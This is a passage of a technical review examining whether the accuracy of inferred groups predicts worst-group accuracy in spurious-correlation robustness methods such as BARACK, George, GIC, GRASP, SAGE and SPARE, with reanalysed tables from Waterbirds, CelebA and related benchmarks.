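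*BARACK* tests whether a classifier's errors in predicting groups affect Group DRO in the same way as random ones. Sohoni and colleagues flipped randomly chosen true labels until their confusion matrix matched that of the classifier's predictions. They then ran Group DRO with the same settings on both sets of labels, and the worst-group accuracies were similar in most cases. On U-MNIST, the classifier's errors did more harm than the random ones when it was trained on few group labels, but the difference shrank as the number of labels grew.

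This helps explain how BARACK can work with poor labels. On a version of the CIFAR-10 image collection with few aeroplanes, where the task is to tell animals from vehicles, its group classifier was 67.9% accurate on the worst group and 83.5% accurate on average. The final model still reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 88.4% for ERM and 97.0% for Group DRO with all the true group labels.

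These errors come from a classifier that learned the relevant groups from true labels, so they may be closer to random than the errors of a clustering that must discover the groups. Clusterings can also be much less accurate. Delzer and Bender report that as few as 20% of the examples in a minority group found by SpRAy had the correct attribute label. For a minority of 5%, a random flip rate of about 17% would produce the same precision, and that rate is well within the range where accuracy fell on CelebA and MultiNLI. Errors in class labels can also be spread evenly or concentrated in minority groups, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tests the two cases separately.

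Another experiment in the *BARACK* paper shows how much the kind of error can matter. Sohoni and colleagues normally give the group classifier each image's class label, which restricts its choice to groups within that class. On the animals and vehicles task, removing this input lowered the classifier's worst-group accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, but lowered the final model's by 8 to 11. One likely reason is that the classifier could now mix the two classes in one group, for example by putting an aeroplane among the birds. Clustering within each class prevents this error, but can still leave all the ducks hidden among other birds.

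## Comparing inference methods by group accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Randomly flipping group labels cannot reproduce the errors that real inference methods make, so comparisons between real methods are also needed, even though these methods often also differ in training method, settings or amount of data. Some comparisons support a link between group accuracy and worst-group accuracy, but others seem to contradict it. In one, inferred groups that matched the true groups well produced a slightly less robust model than groups that matched them no better than chance.

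### Correlations within one benchmark

In the largest comparison, Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used three datasets with more groups or classes. UrbanCars has eight groups, formed from two classes and more than one spurious attribute. SpuCoAnimals has four classes (land birds, water birds, small dogs and big dogs), and about 5% of the training images in each class show the animal against the less common background. SpuCoSun consists of four types of scene with an object pasted in the middle, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes. Each class has three minority groups, each making up only 0.5% of the class.

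On these three datasets, they compared the group inference accuracy of JTT, EIIL and SPARE with the worst-group accuracy of the final models. The correlation was positive on all three and slightly weaker for SPARE. They call it strong but show it only in charts, without coefficients, so we can't tell how many points of worst-group accuracy a given improvement in group inference accuracy would bring.

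They drew combinations of settings at random from a grid, which makes this better evidence than a simple ranking of methods would be. A first-stage setting, such as how long JTT trains before it collects its mistakes, can affect the final model only through the groups. Second-stage settings mostly add scatter, and can add a lot, since on every dataset the worst combination reached at most 30% of the best one's worst-group accuracy.

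However, they scored the groups inferred on the validation images, not the groups they trained on, because this let them choose settings with little compute. In SpuCoSun, the minority groups make up three quarters of each class in the validation set but only 1.5% in the training set. Suppose a method correctly sorts 90% of each group. Its accuracy is 90% on both sets, but its minority precision is 96% in validation and 12% in training. The charts therefore relate worst-group accuracy to how well a method can tell the groups apart, not to the purity of the groups used in training.

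On UrbanCars and SpuCoSun, group accuracy was a better guide to worst-group accuracy than the lowest minority precision of any class. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the balanced validation sets. The validation set of SpuCoAnimals is as skewed as its training set, so a method could reach 95% group accuracy there by assigning every image to a majority group.

### Different groups with the same trainer

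A more controlled comparison keeps the trainer fixed and changes only the groups. Han and Zou did this with three ways of inferring groups and four trainers. To train the classifier that guesses the spurious attribute, their own method, GIC, needs a second set of images, called comparison data, in which the groups occur in different proportions. If $\hat a$ is the guess, the classifier minimizes

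$$H(y,\hat a)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\mathrm{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{comp}}(y\mid\hat a)\right)$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the guess predicts the class label $y$ well. The KL divergence measures how much the relationship between the guess and the class differs between the two sets, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. A guess based on the bird would predict the class equally well in both sets, so the KL term would be zero. A guess based on the background would predict the class less well in the set where the backgrounds are more balanced, so the KL term rewards it. With $\gamma=0$, GIC becomes an ordinary ERM classifier.

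The table gives the worst-group accuracy for each combination. "ERM groups" come from an ordinary classifier's predictions, and "EI" is the group inference step of EIIL. GIC appears twice, with and without class labels in its comparison data. Subsampling and upsampling are two ways to balance the groups. Mixing blends pairs of images that share a class but differ in the attribute, or share the attribute but differ in class.

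| Trainer | Dataset | ERM groups | EI | GIC, labelled | GIC, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Waterbirds | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Group DRO | CelebA | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 79.7% |
| Subsampling | Waterbirds | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | CelebA | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% | 83.1% |
| Upsampling | Waterbirds | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| Upsampling | CelebA | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
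| Mixing | Waterbirds | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Mixing | CelebA | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.5% |

GIC with labelled comparison data beat both ERM groups and EI in all eight rows. EI beat ERM groups in every row except upsampling on Waterbirds, where ERM groups led by 2.5 points. Upsampling with ERM groups is JTT, and Han and Zou based their upsampling settings on those chosen for JTT, which may have favoured it. GIC's unlabelled version was less consistent, losing to EI in two rows and to ERM groups in one.

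The methods' ranking by worst-group accuracy agrees with the quality of their inferred groups, as far as Han and Zou describe it. They plot minority precision and recall but give only ranges in the text. GIC's recall was above 60% on all four datasets and above 80% on all but Waterbirds, and its precision was higher than the other methods' on almost every dataset. As with the larger benchmark, these results support a link between better groups and higher worst-group accuracy, but they don't establish how much worst-group accuracy rises as the groups improve.

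Better inferred groups closed only part of the gap to true group labels. With Group DRO on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.6% with ERM groups to 80.2% with GIC groups, compared with 89.9% with true labels. Keeping GIC's groups but replacing Group DRO with mixing raised accuracy on Waterbirds by 6.1 points, more than switching inference methods did under any fixed trainer. Han and Zou also used true group labels on the validation data to decide when to stop training. Without those labels, GIC's results fell by between 0.3 and 11.2 points, depending on the combination.

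GIC also used more information than the other methods. Its comparison data was the validation set, which in Waterbirds is balanced within each class, so its advantage there may come as much from the balanced data as from a better way of inferring groups. In CelebA, the validation and training sets have almost the same group proportions. When Han and Zou used true labels to make these proportions differ more, GIC's worst-group accuracy rose.

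A coloured-digit experiment varied the amount of comparison data available to GIC. With 10 to 1,000 labelled images, GIC predicted colour poorly and the final model had low worst-group accuracy. Both improved with 3,000 to 10,000 unlabelled images. This is useful evidence that inference accuracy and worst-group accuracy are linked, because the inference method, trainer and task stayed the same throughout.

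### Precision and recall in a single run

Kumar reports that the blurring test flagged 462 of the Waterbirds training images as minority, of which 169 belonged to a minority group, a precision of 36.6%. Its overall recall across the two minority groups was 70.4%.

Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to an easy majority image does little harm. The figures for each class do not support this. In the table, precision and the effective minority share can be calculated from the number of images flagged in each true group.

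| | Land birds on water | Water birds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Minority recall | 70.7% | 69.6% |
| Minority precision | 34% | 51% |
| Effective minority share | 17.7% | 26.5% |
| Accuracy, ERM | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy, inferred groups | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, oracle labels | 89.7% | 85.8% |

Recall is almost the same in the two classes, but precision is much higher for water birds. Inferred groups closed 82% of the gap between ERM and the oracle for water birds on land and 27% for land birds on water. Some of the gain for water birds probably comes from balancing the classes. Only 23% of the training images show water birds, so giving the classes equal weight would make the model predict water birds more often even with random groups. But the oracle run also balanced the classes, and land birds on water still fell 8.7 points short of it, compared with 5.0 for water birds on land.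 This fits the earlier calculation, in which the weight gained by the minority depends mostly on precision, though the comparison covers only two groups in one run on one dataset.

Waterbirds is also an easy case, because its minority groups are small but not tiny and its validation set is balanced. Delzer and Bender chose harder conditions, with little data and an extremely strong spurious correlation that persists in the validation set. They compared true labels with labels from SpRAy's clusters across four correction methods, including Group DRO. They conclude that reliance on group labels limited many of the methods in practice, partly because of SpRAy's weaknesses. The most consistently effective method needs no group labels. It adds images to the training data that have been edited just enough to change the model's decision.

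Their validation set also had so few minority images that choosing between models became unreliable, even with true labels. A difference between the two runs of a method could therefore come from the group labels or from an unlucky choice of model.

### High agreement and low accuracy

The clearest evidence against a link comes from Zeng and colleagues, who compared GRASP with George, EIIL and FeaSP, their own variant that applies GRASP's clustering algorithm to ordinary features instead of loss gradients. All four then used Group DRO. The table covers Waterbirds, COMPAS (a set of criminal records for predicting whether a person will reoffend) and a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points.

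| Groups | Waterbirds ARI | Waterbirds worst group | Synthetic ARI | Synthetic worst group | COMPAS ARI | COMPAS worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 60.8% | – | 66.7% | – | 47.1% |
| EIIL | 0.01 | 69.2% | −0.01 | 66.7% | 0.00 | 5.9% |
| George | 0.28 | 75.2% | 0.60 | 53.3% | 0.20 | 44.2% |
| FeaSP | 0.04 | 14.2% | 0.51 | 66.7% | 0.30 | 44.2% |
| GRASP | 0.75 | 68.5% | 0.69 | 80.0% | 0.55 | 47.4% |
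| Oracle labels | 1.00 | 86.7% | 1.00 | 73.3% | 1.00 | 46.3% |

On Waterbirds, GRASP's inferred groups had by far the highest ARI, but George's model was 6.7 points more accurate than GRASP's on the worst group. EIIL also did slightly better than GRASP, although its ARI was close to zero.

The table leaves out results for CivilComments and for a version of Waterbirds with added outliers. GRASP's published worst-group and average accuracies on CivilComments are identical to those on this version of Waterbirds to four decimal places, and the same is true of George's. The duplication also appears in a second table in the paper. Such different tasks are unlikely to produce the same numbers, so this is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which dataset the numbers belong to.

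Some of the remaining differences are too small to interpret. The accuracies on Waterbirds match whole numbers of images in a test group of 642, the size of each water bird group. On that basis, EIIL leads GRASP by four images and George leads it by 43. On the synthetic data, every worst-group accuracy is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had 15 test points. If so, GRASP's apparent win over the oracle comes from one test point. Zeng and colleagues suggest that GRASP may beat true labels because it concentrates on harder examples, and that the labels in COMPAS may be noisy. But ERM also beat the oracle on COMPAS, so the true groups did not help there.

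Each method chose its training settings using its own inferred groups on the validation data. This lowered both methods' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but did not cause the reversal that put George ahead of GRASP. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with true group labels for the validation data, worst-group accuracy rose to 72.7% for GRASP and 80.5% for George, so George's lead grew slightly, to 7.8 points.

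Differences in training method don't obviously explain the results either. All of the models were logistic regressions on features from the same pretrained network, and all of the inferred groups were used with Group DRO. But the training data differed, because GRASP and FeaSP discard examples that their clustering algorithm treats as outliers. In clean data these would be genuine images, and images from a rare group are more likely than others to look like outliers. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of water birds on land, so losing a few dozen could seriously hurt accuracy on that group. This might also explain why FeaSP reached only 14.2%, far below ERM. Counting the discarded images by true group would test this.

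Much of the puzzle comes from the score itself, because ARI over the whole dataset mostly reflects the known class labels. GRASP's 0.75 is lower than the score for not clustering at all. The next table compares that score with those of some other clusterings, calculated from the group sizes.

| Clustering of the Waterbirds training set | ARI over the whole dataset |
|---|---|
| Each class left as one cluster | 0.87 |
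| The broad split in both classes | 0.78 |
| Each class divided in half at random | 0.39 |
| Minority groups isolated perfectly, each majority group cut into three equal parts | 0.30 |
| Two groups, one with all majority images and one with all minority images | 0.26 |

Balancing the clusters in the broad split more than triples the minority's weight, yet this split scores lower than not clustering at all. A clustering that isolates both minority groups perfectly scores lower than a random division if it also splits the majority groups. George often makes extra clusters, so its score of 0.28 could come from groups that work well for training. The last row is relevant to EIIL, which produces two groups instead of four. If Zeng and colleagues scored those two groups directly, a perfect result would have reached only 0.26. EIIL's score of 0.01 is far below that.

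The reversal on Waterbirds is therefore strong evidence against using ARI to predict worst-group accuracy. It is much weaker evidence against a link between worst-group accuracy and minority precision and recall, because George could easily score higher than GRASP on those measures. In Sohoni and colleagues' own runs, George's clusters captured more than 90% of both minority groups.

### Purity in SAGE

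The purity results for SAGE have a similar problem. Luo and colleagues fine-tune an image generator to produce images in the style of each cluster. They generate more images for small clusters and train a classifier on the real and generated images. They then retrain its last layer on a generated set with the same number of images for each cluster, after merging similar clusters.

The table includes the two usual datasets and MetaShift, which has 1,024 training photographs of cats and dogs. With one cluster per class, purity can be calculated from the group counts.

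| Dataset | Purity, one cluster per class | Purity, SAGE | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 93.7% | 73.2% | 89.5% |
| CelebA | 58.0% | 98.2% | 44.6% | 85.7% |
| MetaShift | 63.2% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 79.1% |

SAGE's clusters on MetaShift are the least pure, yet its worst-group accuracy was higher than that of any other method compared. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates imperfect clustering. Small cluster size also inflates the purity figure, because the 113 clusters contain only about ten images each, and random clusters of that size would have a purity of roughly 65%.

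But the lead over the next best method was 0.8 points, and both results varied by more than that between runs. SAGE's gain over ERM was smaller on MetaShift than on the other two datasets. MetaShift is also a poor test of purity. All training cats are on sofas or beds, all training dogs are with benches or bikes, and all test animals are on shelves. No training images break the correlation, so even perfect clusters could not isolate a minority group. Worst-group accuracy here is just the lower of the accuracies on cats and dogs, in a setting absent from the training set.

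A better test would change only the clusters. Luo and colleagues compared the purity of clusters from three image encoders, and on CelebA it ranged from 87.4% to 98.2%. However, they trained the final classifier only with the purest clusters, so the effect of that difference on worst-group accuracy is unknown.

They did run the opposite test, keeping the clusters fixed and changing how they were used. They retrained the last layer of an ERM-trained network on equal numbers of images from each merged cluster. With real training images, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% on Waterbirds, 69.0% on CelebA and 67.9% on MetaShift. With the same number of generated images, it was 85.9%, 79.5% and 73.4%. The same clusters can therefore give worst-group accuracies that differ by 5.1 to 10.5 points, depending on which images are used for retraining.

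### When inferred groups match or beat true labels

Inferred groups did as well as true ones in several cases in the benchmark by Joshi and colleagues. The table lists the worst-group accuracies for the main methods. SpuCoSun (Fast) is a version of SpuCoSun whose spurious objects are easier to learn.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | EIIL | Group DRO, oracle | SPARE | Group balancing, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
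| Waterbirds | 80.1% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 91.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 88.6% |
| UrbanCars | 56.8% | 68.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 39.0% | 57.4% | 64.9% | 67.1% | 61.6% | 69.9% |
| SpuCoSun | 29.3% | 55.8% | 65.9% | 65.5% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| SpuCoSun (Fast) | 21.9% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 64.7% | 66.3% | 64.4% |

EIIL trains with Group DRO, so the fairest comparison for it is Group DRO with true group labels. True labels gave no measurable advantage on UrbanCars or either version of SpuCoSun, where the two methods were within half a point of each other. EIIL was about two points behind on Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals, and more than ten points behind on CelebA, where it was hardly better than ERM.

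On SpuCoSun, the difficulty of the task itself leaves little room for better group labels to help, at least with the network tested. Joshi and colleagues removed the spurious correlation altogether by masking the area that contains the pasted object, then trained with ERM on the rest of the image. Worst-group accuracy was 71.3%, only slightly above the 69.9% that group balancing with true labels reached on the unmasked images.

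The most striking case is Waterbirds, where SPARE beat both oracle methods, partly because those methods didn't make the best use of the true labels. Two other methods with access to some true group labels reached 90.3% and 90.6%, about a point below SPARE.

The training settings also differed. The selected SPARE model used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight penalty of 0.0001. Both oracle methods used a learning rate a hundred times smaller and a penalty ten thousand times larger. Each method had its own recommended range of settings, so the oracle methods may never have been tested with the values that suited SPARE.

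SPARE also has an upsampling power, which controls how strongly it favours small clusters. The selected value on Waterbirds was 3. If each image's sampling weight is one divided by its cluster's size raised to this power, a power of 1 gives ordinary balancing. With the broad split, raising the power from 1 to 3 would increase the effective minority share from 17% to 32%. With perfect clusters, a power of 3 would give the minority 99.7% of the weight in its class, which is probably far too much. A tuned power can therefore make up for mixed clusters, which may be one reason the correlation between group accuracy and worst-group accuracy was weaker for SPARE.

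The results also depend on the network. When Joshi and colleagues repeated the SpuCoSun experiments with a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50, SPARE reached 86.1% and EIIL 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for group balancing with true labels. On the faster version, SPARE reached 84.7%, EIIL 86.7% and group balancing 78.9%. Other methods again made better use of true labels. PDE, which starts from a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data, reached 89.2% and 87.5% on the two versions, respectively.

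Luo and colleagues found an even larger gap on CelebA. They retrained the last layer of an ERM network on validation images balanced by true group and got a worst-group accuracy of 62.8%. Generated images balanced by cluster gave up to 82.6%. But the standard retraining procedure reaches 88.3% with true labels, so the gap does not show that the clusters were twenty points better than the true groups. The standard procedure averages over many balanced selections and includes a penalty, whereas this experiment used a single random selection without the penalty. That selection had only 728 images because the validation set contains only 182 blond men.

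In all of these cases, the inferred groups beat a use of the true labels that was not the best available. An oracle result is a useful reference for the labels only if both runs use the same trainer, settings and network.

### Whether true labels describe the wrong cue

A different explanation, which Han and Zou give for GIC, is that human labels sometimes describe the spurious attribute poorly, so an algorithm can find more useful groups. Of the CelebA images that GIC put in the wrong group, 91.7% were women with short hair whom it classified as men, and the rest were men with long hair. On Waterbirds, 71.3% of the errors were water backgrounds with prominent trees or greenery, and the rest were land backgrounds with large blue areas. Han and Zou use the term "semantic consistency" for this tendency to group images by appearance.

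They argue that the effect of this misgrouping depends on the training method. It should hurt group balancing, because it puts women in the group that is supposed to contain blond men. If 5% of the blond women in CelebA had short hair and GIC moved all of them, 1,144 women would join the 1,387 men, and the group's precision would fall to 55%. It should help mixing, because blending a blond woman with someone who has short hair breaks the link between blond hair and a female appearance, whereas blending her with a long-haired blond man leaves an image that still looks typically female.

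The main numerical support is a comparison with LISA, the original mixing method, which uses true labels. On CelebA, GIC with mixing reached 89.4% and LISA 89.3%. This 0.1-point lead is much smaller than LISA's standard deviation of 1.1 points. It is also much smaller than the 2.5-point drop, to 86.9%, when GIC with mixing did not use true validation groups to decide when to stop. LISA was ahead on the other three datasets, by 0.1 points on CivilComments, 1.1 on coloured digits and 2.9 on Waterbirds. These results suggest that GIC's errors do little harm when the trainer mixes images, but do not establish that the errors help.

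The results for other trainers offer some indirect support. GIC came much closer to true labels with mixing than with Group DRO, where it was 9.7 points behind on Waterbirds and 5.1 points behind on CelebA. But mixing might simply be less sensitive than Group DRO to any kind of group error. If semantic consistency were the reason, GIC's groups should gain more from the switch to mixing than other inferred groups do. On CelebA, GIC's groups gained 7.3 points, compared with 3.4 for ERM groups and 3.2 for EI. On Waterbirds, however, they gained 6.1 points, less than ERM groups at 6.5 and EI at 8.5.

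The argument that these errors harm group balancing is also questionable. A classifier that uses gender as a shortcut responds to how a face looks, not how it is annotated. If it treats short hair as a sign of being male, the shortcut also fails on blond women with short hair, and giving them more weight could make the classifier rely on it less. The images that lower GIC's measured precision might then improve the model. Training once with GIC's groups and once with true labels flipped at random until they have the same precision and recall would distinguish the two possibilities. Sohoni and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the classifier in *BARACK*.

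## Clusters that follow irrelevant variation or hide the minority

The short-haired women whom GIC misgrouped at least resembled the group they were placed in. A clustering can do much worse by splitting a class along an attribute unrelated to the spurious one or by leaving the minority inside a large cluster. Both failures happen because clustering algorithms divide images along whatever varies most in the features, and nothing in the features marks which variation misleads the classifier.

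K-means, for example, looks for clusters that minimise the total squared distance from each image to its cluster's centre. Suppose a feature takes two values a distance $d$ apart, and a fraction $q$ of $N$ images has one of them. Splitting along this feature lowers the total by $Nq(1-q)d^2$. If half the birds in the 1,000-image class used earlier face left, splitting by pose lowers the total by 250 times the squared distance between the poses. Splitting by background separates only 50 images from the rest and lowers the total by 47.5 times the squared distance between the backgrounds. K-means would therefore split by background only if the backgrounds were more than 2.3 times as far apart as the poses.

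The pose split leaves the minority at 5% of both clusters, so neither group balancing nor Group DRO gains anything.

Clustering can fail to isolate a rare group even when the background is the only feature. Suppose the background is a single number, normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, and the group means are 4 apart. A cut halfway between the means would put 49 minority images and 22 majority images in one cluster. K-means with two clusters puts the cut much further into the majority. Its smaller cluster has all 50 minority images but also about 257 majority images, for a precision of 16%.

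This may be partly why the standard methods Sohoni and colleagues tried often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. But the arithmetic above does not explain all of the failures, because those methods included Gaussian mixtures, which can in principle fit clusters of very different sizes.

Results on Waterbirds also suggest irrelevant splitting. Zeng and colleagues ran k-means with two clusters per class on features from a pretrained network and got an ARI of 0.393, while cutting each class in half at random would score 0.392. An even split that put the whole minority in one half would score 0.398, but it would not help group balancing, because two equal halves already have equal weight.

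### A majority with several parts

Zeng and colleagues also made a toy dataset in which the minority is 20% of its class, so rarity is less of a problem. Each class has 500 points with two features. The first feature is the spurious attribute, and the second mainly spreads out the majority. In one class, the majority consists of four clumps of 100 points each, centred at (1, 5), (1, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 1), and the minority is a single clump at (0, 4). The other class has the same layout with the first coordinate reversed.

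The minority lies 1.4 from the clumps at (1, 5) and (1, 3), while the majority's clumps are up to 4 apart. With two clusters, the best k-means solution for these centres joins the minority to the clump at (1, 5) and puts the other three clumps together. Its total squared distance is about 310, compared with 885 for the correct split. Half of the merged cluster belongs to the minority, so balancing the two clusters would raise the minority's share of the weight from 20% to 25%, compared with 50% under the correct split.

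GRASP avoids this by clustering loss gradients instead of features. For logistic regression, the gradient for a point $x$ with label $y$, either 0 or 1, is

$$\left(\sigma(w^\top x+b)-y\right)\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the model's parameters and $\sigma(w^\top x+b)$ is its predicted probability of label 1. The gradient is therefore the prediction error times the point with a 1 appended. Suppose the points above have label 0 and the model's error is 0.05 on the majority and 0.8 on the minority. The majority clumps at (1, 5) and (1, 1) then move to (0.05, 0.25) and (0.05, 0.05), 0.2 apart, while the minority moves to (0, 3.2). Variation within the majority nearly disappears because the model already classifies the majority correctly.

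On the toy data, k-means reached an ARI of 0.55 with features and 0.84 with gradients. Leaving each class as one cluster would score about 0.68, so clustering the features scored worse than not clustering. On Waterbirds, gradients raised the k-means score from 0.39 to 0.72. That is still below the 0.87 for leaving each class whole, and GRASP's own clusters, which score about the same, gave a less robust model than George's. Clustering gradients also requires a first model that gets the majority right and the minority wrong. If the model fitted every training point, all the gradients would be close to zero.

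Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that gradients hide any subgroups within the majority. They consider this a drawback for exploring a dataset but not for worst-group accuracy.

### Splits into pure pieces

Splitting a true group into several clusters does little harm if each cluster contains only members of that group. On ISIC, a dataset of skin-lesion photographs, George's best cluster for benign lesions without a coloured patch had a recall threshold of only 0.59, but it was almost pure, and joining it with similar clusters raised recall above 0.97. Group DRO doesn't need the clusters to be joined, because it can raise the weight of each one separately, and a low error on every cluster guarantees a low error on the whole group.

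The extra split on ISIC was medically meaningful. In 70% of runs, George separated a cluster of patchless lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy, versus fewer than 7% in every other cluster. ERM's AUROC was 0.957 overall, but it was lower on patchless lesions and lower still on those that had needed a biopsy. The split exposed a group on which the model did worse than on the group Sohoni and colleagues had set out to find.

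Something similar happened on U-MNIST, the digit task in which 8s are rare. In 60% of runs, George split the 7s into two handwriting styles. One small cluster contained many 7s with a bar through the stem. The split is an error according to the digit labels, but it exposed a real weakness in the model, whose accuracy on that cluster was below 90%.

Pure clusters can still be a problem for group balancing. In the toy data, a clustering that found all five clumps of a class would be perfectly pure, but weighting them equally would leave the minority with 20%, the same as its original share. Group DRO could raise the minority clump's weight further, but balancing could do so only if someone first merged the majority's clusters.

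### Too many clusters

Splitting a class into very small clusters is also harmful. Sohoni and colleagues fixed the number of clusters per class on U-MNIST and measured George's worst-group accuracy.

| Clusters per class | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

George performed best with five clusters, the same as the number of digits in each class. With 100 clusters, it did three points worse than ERM. Sohoni and colleagues saw similar trends on the other datasets and attributed the decline to fragmented, less meaningful clusters.

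They also warn that spurious clusters make worst-cluster accuracy too pessimistic and unstable. As a rough calculation, dividing the 12,000 images in the U-MNIST validation set into 200 clusters would put about 60 in each. If a model were 95% accurate on every cluster, at least one cluster would usually have eight or more errors by chance, for an accuracy of 87% or lower. A different validation sample would probably make a different cluster look worst. Group DRO has the same problem in training, because it gives more weight to any cluster with a high loss, even if the loss is high only by chance.

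George's filter on the size and silhouette score of extra clusters is meant to prevent this. Sohoni and colleagues report that their procedure worked significantly better than ordinary clustering. However, the standard version for Waterbirds and CelebA did not split clusters further, because splitting clusters of one-dimensional values tended to create strange intervals.

### Which groupings help

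Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested many ways of dividing data into groups using known attributes. Their starting point was a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex had not helped. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using to predict disease, appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays.

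The experiments reproduce this structure. Each example has a class, a spurious attribute and a second attribute that does not predict the class on its own. In the training data, the spurious attribute matches the class in 95% of examples with one value of the second attribute and 80% of those with the other, or 87.5% overall. In the test data, it matches in only 50%. The table lists the four datasets.

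| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxic or civil | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

Alloula and colleagues ran Group DRO and group balancing with 15 groupings on each dataset. Some groupings used the class and the two attributes, alone or in combination. One had two groups, the examples that followed the spurious correlation and those that broke it. Two others split existing groups in half at random, one consisted of four random groups, and five had between 1% and 50% of their labels wrong. Including runs with two other training methods, they trained 306 models.

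ERM's AUROC was 0.10 to 0.25 lower on the balanced test data than on validation data with the original correlation, depending on the dataset. The next table compares ERM with most of the groupings, averaged over the four datasets and the two training methods. "Lower accuracy" is the lower of the accuracies for the two values of the second attribute. It is less strict than worst-group accuracy because each accuracy pools examples that follow the correlation with examples that break it.

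| Groups used in training | Divergence after balancing | Lower accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 0.527 | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Class | 0.527 | 69.6% | 7.7 points |
| Spurious attribute | 0.527 | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Second attribute | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and class | 0.527 | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Second attribute and class, groups halved | 0.527 | 70.0% | 7.2 points |
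| Spurious attribute and class | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Spurious attribute and class, groups halved | 0.113 | 77.8% | 4.1 points |
| Follows or breaks the correlation | 0.113 | 77.2% | 4.0 points |
| Spurious attribute and class, half the labels wrong | 0.189 | 74.1% | 5.6 points |
| Both attributes and class | 0.000 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by second attribute and class is closest to the pose split, because it divides each class along a feature other than the spurious attribute. It left accuracy about the same as ERM's, while grouping by spurious attribute and class added more than seven points. Grouping by spurious attribute and class also did more to shrink the accuracy gap between the two values of the second attribute, even though those groups ignored that attribute.

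Group DRO could have helped slightly more with the second attribute than with the pose split. The minority (the examples that break the correlation) makes up 5% of one half of the data and 20% of the other. Putting all the weight on the half with 20% would raise the minority's share from 12.5% to 20%, but there was no visible benefit in practice.

Across datasets, the best groupings raised AUROC by more than 0.07 over ERM, and the worst lowered it by up to 0.08. Grouping by the second attribute alone reduced performance in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and training method. The training methods included two others, one that gives each group its own output layer and one that makes the features of different groups more alike. On the digits, the second of these lowered AUROC by as much as 0.14. Random groups also tended to do worse than ERM. Alloula and colleagues attribute this to the training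 methods, which they say are weaker than ERM when the groups carry no useful information.

A developer who chose groups by their accuracy gaps could easily choose the wrong ones here. ERM's test accuracy differed by 19 points between red and green digits but by only about one point between the two background colours, although the background was the misleading feature. Alloula and colleagues conclude that an accuracy gap between groups is not a sufficient reason to train on those groups.

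Randomly splitting each group in half made almost no difference to accuracy. On CivilComments, using more specific identities, such as separate groups for mentions of men and of other genders, also made no significant difference. The result for random splits is compatible with George's poor result at 100 clusters per class, because the splits produced only eight groups. They also divided every group into the same number of pieces, so balancing gave each original group the same weight as before. A clustering that splits the majority into more pieces than the minority would give the majority more weight.

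### How divergence explains the results

Alloula and colleagues explain these results by how closely reweighting can make the training data resemble the test data. The class and the two attributes have eight combinations, each with a share of $u_i=1/8$ in the test data. If $t_i$ is the share of combination $i$ in the reweighted training data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is

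$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{8}u_i\log\frac{u_i}{t_i}$$

The paper prints this divergence in the opposite direction, but its reported values match the direction used here. A value of zero means the distributions are identical. The original training data has a divergence of 0.527. Balancing by second attribute and class does not change this value because the four groups they form are already equal in size.

Balancing by spurious attribute and class reduces the divergence to 0.113. The spurious attribute then matches the class in half of the data overall, but in 73% of examples with one value of the second attribute and 36% of those with the other. A model could exploit this by using the spurious attribute differently for each value of the second. Balancing all eight combinations of class and the two attributes removes this pattern and brings the divergence to zero. It also gave the highest accuracy, though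 its lead of 1.3 points is about the size of the variation between runs.

The same calculation helps explain why wrong labels did limited damage. Performance declined once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but it stayed above ERM. If wrong labels keep the original group sizes, as the calculation assumes, about 53% of the examples listed in a minority group would belong there even with half the labels wrong. If half of the attribute labels were instead flipped at random within each class, only 12.5% would belong there.

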